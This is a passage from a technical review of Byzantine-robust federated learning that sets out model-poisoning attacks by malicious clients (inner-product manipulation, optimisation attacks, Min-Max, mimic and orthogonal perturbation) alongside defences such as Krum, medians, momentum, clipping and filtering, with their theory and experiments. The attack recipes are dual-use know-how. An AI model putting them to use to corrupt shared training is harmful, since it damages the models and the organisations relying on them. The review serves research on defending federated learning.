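In *Fall of Empires*, Cong Xie, Sanmi Koyejo and Indranil Gupta first considered the direction of the aggregate. For training to make progress, the aggregate's inner product with the true gradient must be positive on average. Limiting the distance between the two does not guarantee this when the gradient is small.

Suppose a model has one parameter and a rule keeps the aggregate within 0.5 of the true gradient. If the gradient is 10, the worst possible output is 9.5, and training barely slows. If the gradient is 1, the worst output is 0.5. If it is 0.3, the output can be −0.2, and the step raises the loss. Batch noise usually persists after the gradient has become small, so a rule whose error is proportional to the noise eventually allows steps in the wrong direction.

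In the attack, every malicious client sends −c times the average honest update, where c is positive. Against Krum, c should be small so that the malicious updates stay near the honest ones. In the paper's example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.22, and three attackers send −0.1. The attackers' Krum score is 0.0244, lower than the best honest score of 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest average.

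Attacking the median takes even less care, because the attackers only have to send values that are all lower, or all higher, than the honest ones. If honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. With 12 attackers among 25 clients, the median becomes the lowest of the 13 honest values. For normally distributed noise, that value is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attack reverses the gradient's sign in any coordinate where the gradient is smaller than 1.67 standard deviations.

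The theorem in *Fall of Empires* gives a more cautious threshold of 0.29 standard deviations for noise of any shape, which is too general. Suppose that an honest value is 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 otherwise. The gradient is 0.01, below the threshold of about 0.029, yet the median cannot be negative because no honest value is. The theorem for Krum, by contrast, is too restrictive. At c = 0.1 it requires more than 884 honest clients, but the attack worked with 14.

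The experiments trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients and gave the attackers full knowledge of the honest updates. Twelve clients were malicious in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum, the most that each rule is meant to tolerate. The attackers waited until the model had made some progress. Training then failed under the median for every positive c tested, and under Krum for small values but not for c = 10. With averaging, 11 clients sending −c times the honest average would only have cut the step to about half its proper length at c = 0.1, but would have reversed it at c = 10.

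Earlier experiments had come close to finding this. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested a reversed gradient, but gave it a large magnitude, which made it easy for Krum to discard. Yin and colleagues had flipped training labels, which probably put malicious values on both sides of the honest ones.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta argue that a bounded distance is not enough, though they do not call the older theorems wrong. Their criticism holds for the median, but Krum's theorem already guarantees a positive inner product, so the attack can succeed only where the variance condition fails. With 11 attackers out of 25, the condition requires a gradient more than 58 times as long as the typical noise. An ordinary training run is unlikely to stay in that range.

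The weakness extends beyond these two rules. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proves that any method which combines each round's updates without considering who sent them, or what those clients sent before, must fail on some strongly convex problem. However many rounds it runs, its expected excess loss on that problem is at least on the order of the fraction of malicious clients times the noise variance, divided by the curvature of the loss. The result covers Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, and it led to defences based on momentum, which average each client's updates over time.

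### Optimising against a known rule

The attacks so far use a fixed recipe. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, instead gave the attacker an optimisation problem to solve in every round. Let s be a list of +1s and −1s recording whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack. If the server would have computed the model w and now computes w′, the attacker chooses the malicious updates to maximise

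sᵀ(w − w′)

This pushes as many parameters as possible, as far as possible, against the direction of training.

For Krum, the attacker starts from the current model and shifts every parameter by the same amount λ in the wrong direction. The other malicious clients send near-copies so that this model has close neighbours. The attacker first sets λ to an upper bound, then halves it until Krum selects the malicious model.

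To attack the trimmed mean or the median, malicious clients send values just beyond the most extreme honest value on the wrong side. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the trimmed mean discards the 20 malicious values and the 20 honest values at the other end. If the honest values are normally distributed, the average of the remaining 60 is about 0.42 standard deviations from the honest mean, and the median moves by about 0.32.

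Fang and colleagues used these numbers of clients in their main experiments. The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that a neural network misclassified. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and models of the 20 compromised clients.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
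| Median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |

On images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer, attackers with full knowledge raised the error rate from 17 per cent with the median and trimmed mean, and from 29 per cent with Krum, to between 63 and 81 per cent. On a small breast cancer dataset with 30 features, they raised it from 2 or 3 per cent to between 15 and 18 per cent. The attacks became effective when more than 10 to 15 per cent of clients were malicious.

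Attacks were much more effective when the attacker knew which aggregation rule was in use. In tests with logistic regression, an attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 12 to 15 per cent, and an attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

Fang and colleagues write that the theoretical error rates "still hold" under their attacks, and they attribute the damage to the constants that such rates leave out. For example, an error of 100/√s has the same order as one of 1/√s. This is a reasonable criticism of the theorems, but it probably doesn't explain these results. The theorems for the median and the trimmed mean assume that all clients draw from the same distribution, but in the main experiments half of the images of each digit went to one group of ten clients.

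Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) later repeated the attack in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, using MNIST with evenly distributed data and again with 20 attackers among 100 clients. Accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 1.7 under the median, but still fell by 20.5 under Krum. The two papers trained different networks, so the comparison is loose, but uneven data seem to account for much of the original damage to the coordinate-wise rules.

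Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence. The server keeps a small validation set, tests how the aggregate changes when it leaves out each client, and removes the clients that do the most harm. With 100 validation examples, one version fully restored the trimmed mean's accuracy under the attack designed for it. Krum's error fell only from 72 to 58 per cent, or to 48 with the best version.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr got around the test by having all malicious clients send enormous vectors. The robust rule excludes these vectors whether or not the server leaves one out, so every client appears equally harmless and some malicious clients pass the selection. In their MNIST experiment, this cut accuracy from 96.1 to about 12 per cent. The size of the drop suggests that the server then took a plain average of the selected vectors. Fang and colleagues describe applying a robust rule at that stage,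 which should discard enormous vectors, so their defence may be less vulnerable than this result implies.

### Attacks that do not need to know the rule

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also simplified the optimisation. Their attacker starts from the average honest update, picks a harmful direction, and searches for the largest step in that direction that achieves the attacker's goal. The direction can be the negative of the average update, of its signs, or of the standard deviations. The best choice depends on the task, so the attacker first tries all three in a small simulation.

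An attacker who knows the rule simply runs it to find out how far to go. One who doesn't can use either of two limits:

- In the Min-Max attack, the malicious update's distance from any honest update must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates.
- In the Min-Sum attack, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest client.

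The Min-Max and Min-Sum limits allow larger shifts than *A Little Is Enough* when attackers are a small minority. With ten attackers among 50 clients, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift, z, of about 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.47 in the preprint's version. Min-Max and Min-Sum allow a shift of about one standard deviation if the noise is independent across parameters.

The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 when ten of the 50 clients were malicious, the data was evenly distributed and the attackers knew the honest updates. The second column gives the accuracy without an attack, in per cent, and the columns after it give the number of percentage points each attack removed. "Tailored" means that the attacker also knew the rule and used the new method.

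| Rule | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

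Attackers who knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest updates did almost as well, lowering accuracy by 30 to 41 points with the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum. Keeping the rule secret therefore offers little protection. The damage was smaller on MNIST, where accuracy under the median never fell by more than 4.4 points. It was also smaller when the server used only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round, since some rounds included few attackers or none. For example, the tailored attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 14 points instead of 45.8.

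Uneven data can't explain the damage this time, and the number of attackers was within the limit for every rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the attacked models still converged, but to poor solutions, an outcome the theorems do not rule out for neural networks. Noise had presumably also voided the guarantees of Krum and Bulyan, but the median and the trimmed mean failed mainly because their guarantee implies little about accuracy.

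### Filtering along one direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer, or DnC, which exploits the fact that all the malicious updates lean the same way. In each round the server does the following:

1. It picks a random subset of parameters, 10,000 in the experiments, and ignores the rest for now.
2. It subtracts the average from every update and finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
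3. It scores each client by the squared length of its update's projection onto that direction.
4. It removes the clients with the highest scores, as many as there are assumed attackers or a set multiple of that number.
5. It averages the full updates of those who remain.

The server can repeat the first four steps with other random subsets and keep only the clients that pass every time, but the main experiments ran the steps only once.

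The supporting lemma assumes that honest and malicious updates each have variance at most σ² in every direction. If their means are at least √(6/ε) · σ apart, the projection separates the two groups. When a fifth of the clients are malicious (ε = 0.2), this threshold is about 5.5σ. Shifting each of 10,000 parameters by one standard deviation puts the means 100σ apart, well above the threshold. If the means are less than 5.5σ apart, malicious updates may go undetected, but they can move the average by only about 1.1σ, however many parameters the model has.

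The two groups count as "separated" when less than a fraction ε of each falls on the wrong side of a cut-off, so up to a fifth of the malicious updates could survive in this case. The lemma also describes whole distributions, while a server must estimate the direction from perhaps 50 updates.

Even so, DnC did much better than the older rules on evenly distributed data. The strongest attack against it was an adaptive one whose designers knew everything about DnC except its random choice of parameters. With a fifth of the clients malicious, this attack lowered accuracy by 6.1 and 6.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with two different networks, by 1.9 points on MNIST and by 1.8 points on a dataset of shopping records. On the first CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell by 36.8 points under the best older rule.

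DnC broke down on FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting from 3,400 people, each of whom acts as one client. Attackers who knew the honest updates reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 7.3 per cent, while those who didn't reduced it by at most 12.7 percentage points. People's handwriting differs so much that the honest updates spread out in several directions, and the direction of greatest variation no longer identifies the attackers. DnC's guarantee was better than the weak one it replaced, but it still required clients to be similar.

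### How the attacks fared later

The attacks of 2019 hide within the noise in honest updates, so a defence can weaken them by reducing that noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) credits earlier experiments with showing that momentum helps some robust rules withstand both *A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires*. Methods from 2026 still combine momentum with a robust rule, including those in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026).

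However, success against the original attacks is fairly weak evidence that a defence is robust. Özfatura and colleagues note that the attacks' designers had not accounted for momentum, and that redesigned versions get past a momentum-based defence that had resisted the originals.

Researchers have also strengthened the old attacks to test defences more thoroughly. In their 2021 experiments, Guerraoui and colleagues fixed the size of each attack in advance, at one standard deviation for *A Little Is Enough* and c = 0.1 for *Fall of Empires*. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) searches a range of sizes in every round and uses the most damaging one, so a defence cannot pass just because the attacker chose a poor value of z or c.

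## Momentum, clipping and unequal data, 2020 to 2026

The attacks of 2019 repeat a small shift in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* proved that a server cannot always recover from these attacks, however long it trains, if it ignores who sent each update and what they sent before.

### Why the server needs a memory

The proof sets up an honest case and an attacked case that look the same to such a server. Suppose 100 clients train a model with a single parameter x. In the honest case, no client is malicious. A client's gradient is usually x, but with a probability of 4 per cent the client draws a rare example and its gradient is x − 5. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the best value of x is 0.2.

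In the attacked case, the honest clients always send x, and the best value is 0. In each round, about four of the 24 malicious clients send x − 5 and the rest send x, copying the pattern that chance produces in the honest case. The server therefore receives about 96 copies of x and four of x − 5 in both cases. A rule that ignores which client sent each value must treat the two cases the same way, so it is wrong in at least one of them. More rounds don't help, because they bring the same mix of values.

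A server that keeps records can distinguish the honest case from the attacked one. After 50 rounds it has seen about 200 rare values, which come from across the group in the honest case but all from the same 24 clients in the attacked case. This works only if the attackers cannot change identity. If a different set of clients may be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every method, with or without memory. *Learning from History* suggests registering participants in advance. That is easy in a data centre but probably harder with millions of phones, many of which take part too rarely to build up a history.

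Özfatura and colleagues tested whether the damage from *A Little Is Enough* comes from repeating the shift in the same direction. They found that the shifts in consecutive rounds had a cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the sign of the shift every other round without changing its size, training with a trimmed mean, which the original attack defeats, converged normally.

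### Momentum and centred clipping

The remedy in *Learning from History* has two parts. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, called momentum, and sends that average instead of the latest gradient:

mₜ = (1 − β) · gₜ + β · mₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the client's new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, the client averages over roughly its last 100 gradients, and the standard deviation of the honest noise falls at least tenfold. A shift that points the same way in every round doesn't average out. An attacker who could hide one standard deviation from the mean without momentum would be ten or more standard deviations away with it, and has to shift less to stay hidden.

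The server then combines the momentum vectors by centred clipping. It starts from a reference point v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

new aggregate = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

The server leaves a client's value unchanged if it is within distance τ of the reference, and otherwise shortens its difference from the reference to length τ. In the averaging example, nine of the ten clients are honest and send values between 0.8 and 1.2, while the tenth sends −59. If the reference is the previous aggregate of 0.9 and τ is 0.5, the honest values all count in full and the server treats −59 as 0.4. The new aggregate is 0.94, and any other malicious value below 0.4 would give the same result.

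The theorem on clipping applies when the fraction ε of malicious clients is at most a tenth. If the expected squared distance between two honest updates is at most ρ², the expected squared error is at most 4,000 · ε · ρ², plus a term that depends on the starting point. With two attackers among 25 clients, the first term alone allows the aggregate to lie about 18ρ from the honest average, which is far for a rule meant to stay close to it. *Learning from History* does not optimise the constants.

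For training as a whole, the theorem is more encouraging. Averaged over T rounds, the squared gradient is at most of the order of

σ · √( (1/n + cε) / T )

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient and c is the constant of the aggregation rule. This tends to zero as training goes on, which no memoryless rule can guarantee. But c is 4,000 for centred clipping. With 25 clients, two attackers raise the term in the inner brackets from 0.04 to about 320, so the bound needs at least 8,000 times as many rounds to reach the same value. The proof settles that momentum removes the obstacle in principle. It doesn't show that a training run of ordinary length is safe.

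Centred clipping with momentum performed much better in experiments than the constants suggest. On CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers, both under *A Little Is Enough* with five malicious clients (20 per cent) and under *Fall of Empires* with 11 (44 per cent). The clipping theorem covers only up to 10 per cent.

### An attack on the reference point

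Özfatura and colleagues thought these results gave "a false sense of security", because neither attack used the reference point. The server broadcasts the model after every round, so an attacker who knows the step size can calculate the last aggregate, which is the next reference point, from two successive models.

Clipping removes much of the older attacks' strength. In *A Little Is Enough*, a malicious client adds a shift to the current honest average. If the honest average lies 3 units from the reference, the shift adds 1 unit at a right angle, and the clipping threshold τ is 1, the server shortens the client's total difference from the reference from about 3.2 units to 1. This leaves only 0.3 units of the shift and 0.95 units in the honest direction, so the malicious client mostly helps training.

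The new attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation, starts from the reference point instead. The malicious client adds a shift of length τ at a right angle to the direction of recent training. The server doesn't shorten this shift, because clipping depends only on distance from the reference point, not on direction. Momentum helps the attacker by keeping the direction of training steady, so the shifts at right angles to it also stay aligned from round to round.

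With five malicious clients out of 25, β = 0.99 and τ = 1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 48.9 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent under *A Little Is Enough*. Five attackers are twice as many as the clipping theorem allows, so a test with fewer attackers is fairer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same settings.

| Malicious clients out of 25 | Equal data, *A Little Is Enough* | Equal data, new attack | Unequal data, *A Little Is Enough* | Unequal data, new attack |
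|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 86.8 | 79.6 | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 81.0 | 37.0 |

Two attackers are within the theorem's limit, and with equal data they lower the model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. This doesn't contradict a bound as loose as 18ρ. The convergence theorem also guarantees only a small gradient. Özfatura and colleagues infer from the training loss that their attack leads the model to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction.

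They also proposed a repair in which the server divides the clients into small groups, clips one group's average at a time and moves the reference point after each group, so that attackers can't predict where it will be. This brought accuracy under the new attack close to the level without attackers. But the other attacks in the test were all older and none was designed for the repaired rule, just as centred clipping had looked safe when it was tested against attacks that weren't designed for it.

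### Honest clients with unusual data

The table also shows how much worse results get when clients hold different data. Momentum and larger batches reduce the noise within each client, but not the differences between clients. If one hospital treats a rare disease, its updates will differ from everyone else's in every round, as an attacker's would.

Rules that look for a typical client can fail on unequal data even without an attacker. If half the clients send −1 and half send 1, the right answer is about 0, but Krum returns −1 or 1 because it always picks a value that some client sent. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients. The data was split unevenly among the clients by digit, and some digits were much rarer than others. Averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy, Krum 89.9,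 the geometric median 82.6 and the coordinate-wise median 80.4. The low scores correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who also wrote *Learning from History*, turned this weakness into an attack called mimic, in which all the malicious clients copy the updates of one honest client. Suppose four honest clients send −1 and three send 1. Two attackers who copy a client at 1 move the median from −1 to 1, but move the average only from about −0.14 to 0.11. A filter cannot tell the attackers from the client they copy, because their updates are identical.

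Under the mimic attack, with five attackers among 25 clients, Krum's accuracy on MNIST was 90.4 per cent when all clients had similar data and 37.3 per cent when they didn't. The geometric median's accuracy fell from 92.9 to 78.9 per cent. Accuracy fell much less with centred clipping, from 93.2 to 91.5 per cent, and with plain averaging, from 93.2 to 92.7 per cent.

In their remedy, bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in buckets of s, and passes only the averages to the robust rule. Each average mixes several clients' data, which divides the variance by s. But one attacker contaminates a whole bucket. With 25 clients and buckets of two, five attackers can contaminate five of 13 buckets, raising the malicious share from 20 per cent of clients to 38 per cent of buckets.

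Under the mimic attack with unequal data, buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy from 37.3 to 53.2 per cent and the geometric median's from 78.9 to 91.2 per cent. The theory covers the geometric median in this test, but not Krum. Under the theory, the bucket size is the largest malicious share the rule can tolerate divided by the actual share, rounded down. Krum can tolerate just under a quarter, so with a fifth of the clients malicious its bucket size is one, which means no bucketing.

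### Nearest-neighbour mixing and a common scale

In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues replaced the random shuffle with a fixed procedure. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself, and then applies the robust rule. Suppose five honest clients send −1 and four send 1, so the honest average is −0.11, and one attacker copies a client that sent −1. Krum alone returns −1. Mixing turns each −1 into −0.33 and each 1 into −0.11, and Krum then returns −0.33, which is much closer to the honest average.

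Allouah and colleagues compared rules using the ratio that Bareilles and colleagues later called κ*. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any set of n − f honest clients, its squared error in estimating the average of their updates is at most κ times the average squared distance of those updates from that average.

Allouah and colleagues proved κ = 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) for a slightly altered version of Krum that leaves f updates out of each score instead of f + 1. With 25 clients, this gives 6.3 for one attacker and 8 for five. The coefficient never falls below 6, however few attackers there are, while the lower bound of f/(n − 2f) falls to zero. The medians have the same problem, but the trimmed mean's coefficient does shrink with the number of attackers, from 2.7 for five to 0.27 for one.

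If a rule has coefficient κ, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

This bound goes to zero with f, so its order is the best possible. With one attacker among 25 clients, Krum's coefficient drops from 6.3 to 2.4. But the factor of 8 makes the bound worse than Krum's once about a tenth of the clients are malicious. With five attackers among the 25, the coefficient is 18, compared with 8 for Krum alone.

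Allouah and colleagues used more attackers than that in their experiments. They trained on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very unequal data, and ran five attacks against each defence. The table shows the coefficients calculated from their formulas and each defence's lowest accuracy, in per cent, across the five attacks. Without attackers, the model reached 98 per cent accuracy.

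| Rule | κ alone | κ with mixing | Accuracy alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 23.8 | 10 | 36 | 70 |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 19 | 43 | 75 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 11.9 | 27 | 43 | 79 |

Mixing clearly helped, and bucketing made the geometric median worse. But the proven coefficients rise in every row where the accuracy improves, so the theorem can't explain why mixing worked here. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge something similar for the trimmed mean, which already had the best possible order without mixing, and suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain. The accuracies are the highest that each model reached at any time during training, which probably makes all the defences look better than they are.

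### How many attackers unequal data allow

The convergence theorem in *Fixing by Mixing* assumes that the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean is at most G² for all parameter values. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line by least squares. For example, if one client's gradient is θ, where θ is the parameter, and another's is always 0, their mean is θ/2 and the average squared distance from it is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed bound once θ is large enough.

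They therefore let the differences grow with the gradient. Honest clients satisfy (G, B)-dissimilarity if, at every setting of the parameters,

average squared distance from the mean gradient ≤ G² + B² · ‖mean gradient‖²

In the example, the squared mean is also θ²/4, so B = 1 and G = 0. More generally, if only one honest client in k has data relevant to a parameter, and the others' gradients are zero, B² = k − 1. B is 1 if half the honest clients have relevant data and 2 if a fifth do.

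Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

The limit is the usual one half when B = 0, a third when B = 1 and a sixth when B = 2.

An example with 12 clients shows where the limit comes from. Eight have no data on a certain parameter and send zeros. Two others report data favouring the value 0, and the last two report data favouring 100. One of these pairs is malicious, but the server can't know which. Honest clients outnumber attackers ten to two, but only two of the honest clients have relevant data, so B = 2. Any value the server chooses is wrong by at least 50 in one of the two cases, and the attackers could make the error larger by choosing a million instead of 100. In this kind of example, the breakdown point is where there are as many attackers as honest clients with relevant data.

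Below the limit some error still remains. For the squared gradient, the lower bound is

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

With 100 clients and ten attackers, this is about 0.03G² for B = 0 and 0.06G² for B = 2. With 16 attackers, just below the limit for B = 2, it is G².

Practitioners had already noticed that defences fail well before half the clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers. They combined mixing with Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians, and all four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. A breakdown point of a quarter would correspond to B² = 2. They could only estimate B roughly, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but is a weak test of it.

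### What a better rule cannot change

These limits hold for any algorithm, regardless of its computing power or how many rounds it runs, because the server receives identical information in the honest and attacked cases. A new way of combining updates can approach the bounds but not pass them. For example, if only two honest clients have data on a rare disease, two attackers can send updates that contradict theirs, and no rule will let the server determine which pair is honest.

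The assumptions can change. Karimireddy and colleagues note that unequal data are no longer an obstacle when the server holds the entire training set, although this gives up the main attraction of federated learning. An organisation can also reduce the number of attackers by checking who takes part. The bounds describe the hardest problem with a given G and B, so a particular task may be easier.

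Large models may avoid part of this problem. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients are zero at the best solution, so G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum and a suitable robust rule can then converge fully, provided B² < 1/(60cε), where c is again the rule's constant. This condition is very strict, since B² must be below 1/6 even with c = 1 and a tenth of the clients malicious. A large model also does not raise the limit on the number of attackers, because the example with 12 clients already has G = 0.

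Existing rules also fall well short of what the impossibility results permit. In the convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues, a rule with coefficient κ leaves a lasting error of κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² < 1. With 25 clients and five attackers, a rule with the lowest possible coefficient, 1/3, could handle B up to 1.7, while Krum's coefficient of 8 covers B only up to 0.35. With the tighter bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved in 2026, the limit is 0.36 for Krum and 0.48 for MultiKrum. Some of the gap comes from loose bounds in the proofs, and better analysis may close that part.

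### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

Nearly all of these methods require the true number of attackers, f, but a real server has to prepare for a guessed number, f̂. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the consequences of a wrong guess.

Underestimating the number of attackers can make a defence useless. If a trimmed mean discards one value at each end and two of the ten clients send −59, one −59 stays in the average, and the attackers can make that value as extreme as they like. Chen and colleagues proved that for every f̂ there is a rule that is robust against f̂ attackers but has no guarantee against f̂ + 1.

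Guessing too high is safer but has a price. Any rule that is robust against f̂ attackers has, when only f are present, a coefficient of at least

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

With 25 clients and one attacker, the minimum is 0.04 for a server that prepares for one, 0.26 for a server that prepares for five, and 1 for a server that prepares for 12.

Defending against attackers can cause error even when nobody attacks. Suppose 20 honest clients send 0 and five honest clients send 1. The true average is 0.2, but a server prepared for five attackers has to output 0, because the five might be malicious, and the other 20 all sent 0. *Learning from History* had required a robust rule to return the exact average when there are no attackers, but its definition lets the server know the malicious fraction. A server that doesn't know this fraction can't both meet that requirement and protect against five attackers.

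Chen and colleagues also showed that mixing followed by Krum comes within a factor of 84 of the minimum, so the formula has the right order. The constant is too large for much practical use. With 25 clients, one attacker and f̂ = 5, the minimum is 0.26 and the guarantee is 22, while their bound for Krum without mixing is 7.6.

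## Bounds that do not grow with model size, 2016 to 2023

The worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and Krum grows with the square root of d, the number of parameters. These methods also have trouble with unequal data and a wrong guess at the number of attackers, but those problems would arise even in a model with one parameter. In 2016, computer scientists found the first fast averaging methods whose error largely avoids growing with d, and by 2022 others had applied them to federated learning.

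### How small errors add up

Suppose that ten of 100 clients are malicious. For each parameter, an honest client sends 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, independently across parameters. The honest values have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9. The attackers always send −1, and the server uses a trimmed mean that discards the ten highest and ten lowest values. This removes the attackers' values, but it also removes most of the 3s, since only about nine clients send one. The output averages about 0.03, which is 0.3 standard deviations below the honest mean.

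Any rule that handles each parameter separately can have an error that grows with the number of parameters. If the server knows only the variance of the honest values, a fraction ε of them could be extreme enough to shift the mean by about √ε standard deviations, so the server can't tell whether such values are honest. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each parameter, so an error of √ε in each of d parameters gives a total of √(εd). With ε = 0.1, that is about 0.32 standard deviations for one parameter and 316 for a million. Choudhary and colleagues call rules with this factor of √d weak aggregators and rules without it strong aggregators.

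Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that with milder, normally distributed noise, the median's error in each parameter is of order ε instead of √ε, but the total error still contains a factor of √d.

Even the geometric median has the same problem when all the attackers pull in one direction. With a million parameters, noise puts each honest update about 1,000 standard deviations from the average, each in a different direction, so an honest update does little to prevent a much smaller shift in any other direction. By this reasoning, ten attackers among 100 clients can shift the geometric median by roughly 110 standard deviations.

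Errors of this size are obvious when the updates are projected onto the right direction. If the model in the example with the 3s has a million parameters, one such direction is the one where all the parameters increase equally. Along it, the honest updates lie within a few units of 300, the attackers' updates are at −1,000, and the trimmed mean's output is at about 27.

### Checking every direction

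The Tukey median is a point near the middle of the updates along every direction, including diagonal ones. For normally distributed noise, its total error is of order ε standard deviations, regardless of the number of parameters.

There are infinitely many directions to check, and computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, so every known algorithm becomes impractically slow as d grows. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a simpler method that checks a finite grid of directions, but the grid needs on the order of 2^d of them, which for 1,000 parameters is a 302-digit number. In 1997, Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that the methods of the day seemed unusable even on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

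*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) presented the first algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and have an error that does not depend on d. Lai, Rao and Vempala independently found another fast method in the same year. Its error has an extra factor of √(log d), which is below 4 for a million parameters.

### Filtering

The most practical of the 2016 algorithms, filtering, checks only one direction at a time. In one common version, all clients start with equal weights, and the server does the following:

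1. It computes the weighted average of the updates and finds the direction v in which they vary most. This is the eigenvector of their covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue.
2. If the variance along v is below a threshold, it returns the average.
3. Otherwise, it computes each update's squared distance from the average along v, written τᵢ.
4. It multiplies each client's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the largest of these squared distances. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and goes back to the first step.

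In the earlier example with nine honest values near 1 and a malicious −59, the average is −5. The attacker's squared distance from it is 2,916 and a typical honest client's is 36. After one pass, the attacker has no weight, each honest client keeps about 99 per cent of its weight, and the weighted average is 1.

The DnC defence of 2021 uses the same kind of projection, but removes a fixed number of clients without checking whether the remaining variance is acceptable. Filtering's guarantee depends on that check. To move the average, attackers must send updates that lie, on average, far from the honest ones in some direction, which inflates the variance there. If they scatter their updates in random directions to keep the variance low in every direction, their effects mostly cancel.

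To make this exact, let Δ be the distance between the attackers' average and the honest average. The attackers shift the overall average by εΔ, and they add at least ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two averages. If no direction has a variance above the threshold ξ, then

shift ≤ √( ε · ξ / (1 − ε) )

With ten attackers among 100 clients and a threshold of nine times the honest variance, the shift is at most one honest standard deviation. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

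The filter also takes some weight from honest clients, so the proof must show that it takes more from the attackers. In the same example, whenever the variance exceeds the threshold, the attackers account for at least 81 per cent of the total squared distance along v. Each pass removes weight in proportion to squared distance, so the attackers lose more than four times as much weight as the honest clients. By the time the attackers have no weight left, the honest clients should have lost less than 3 per cent of the total weight.

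### The stability condition

The argument assumes that the honest updates have a small variance in every direction and that their average hardly moves when the filter removes a few of them. Diakonikolas and Kane combine these requirements in a condition called stability. Scale the updates so that the honest variance is at most 1. The honest updates are (ε, δ)-stable if, after the removal of any fraction ε of them, both of these hold in every direction:

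- their average is within δ of the true mean
- their variance is within δ²/ε of 1.

If the honest updates are stable and the variance of all the updates together is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the overall average is within order δ + √(ελ) of the true mean. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes this fact as the starting point of many robust estimation algorithms. If all the server knows about the honest updates is that their variance is at most σ² in every direction, δ is of order √ε, and the final error is of order

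√ε · σ

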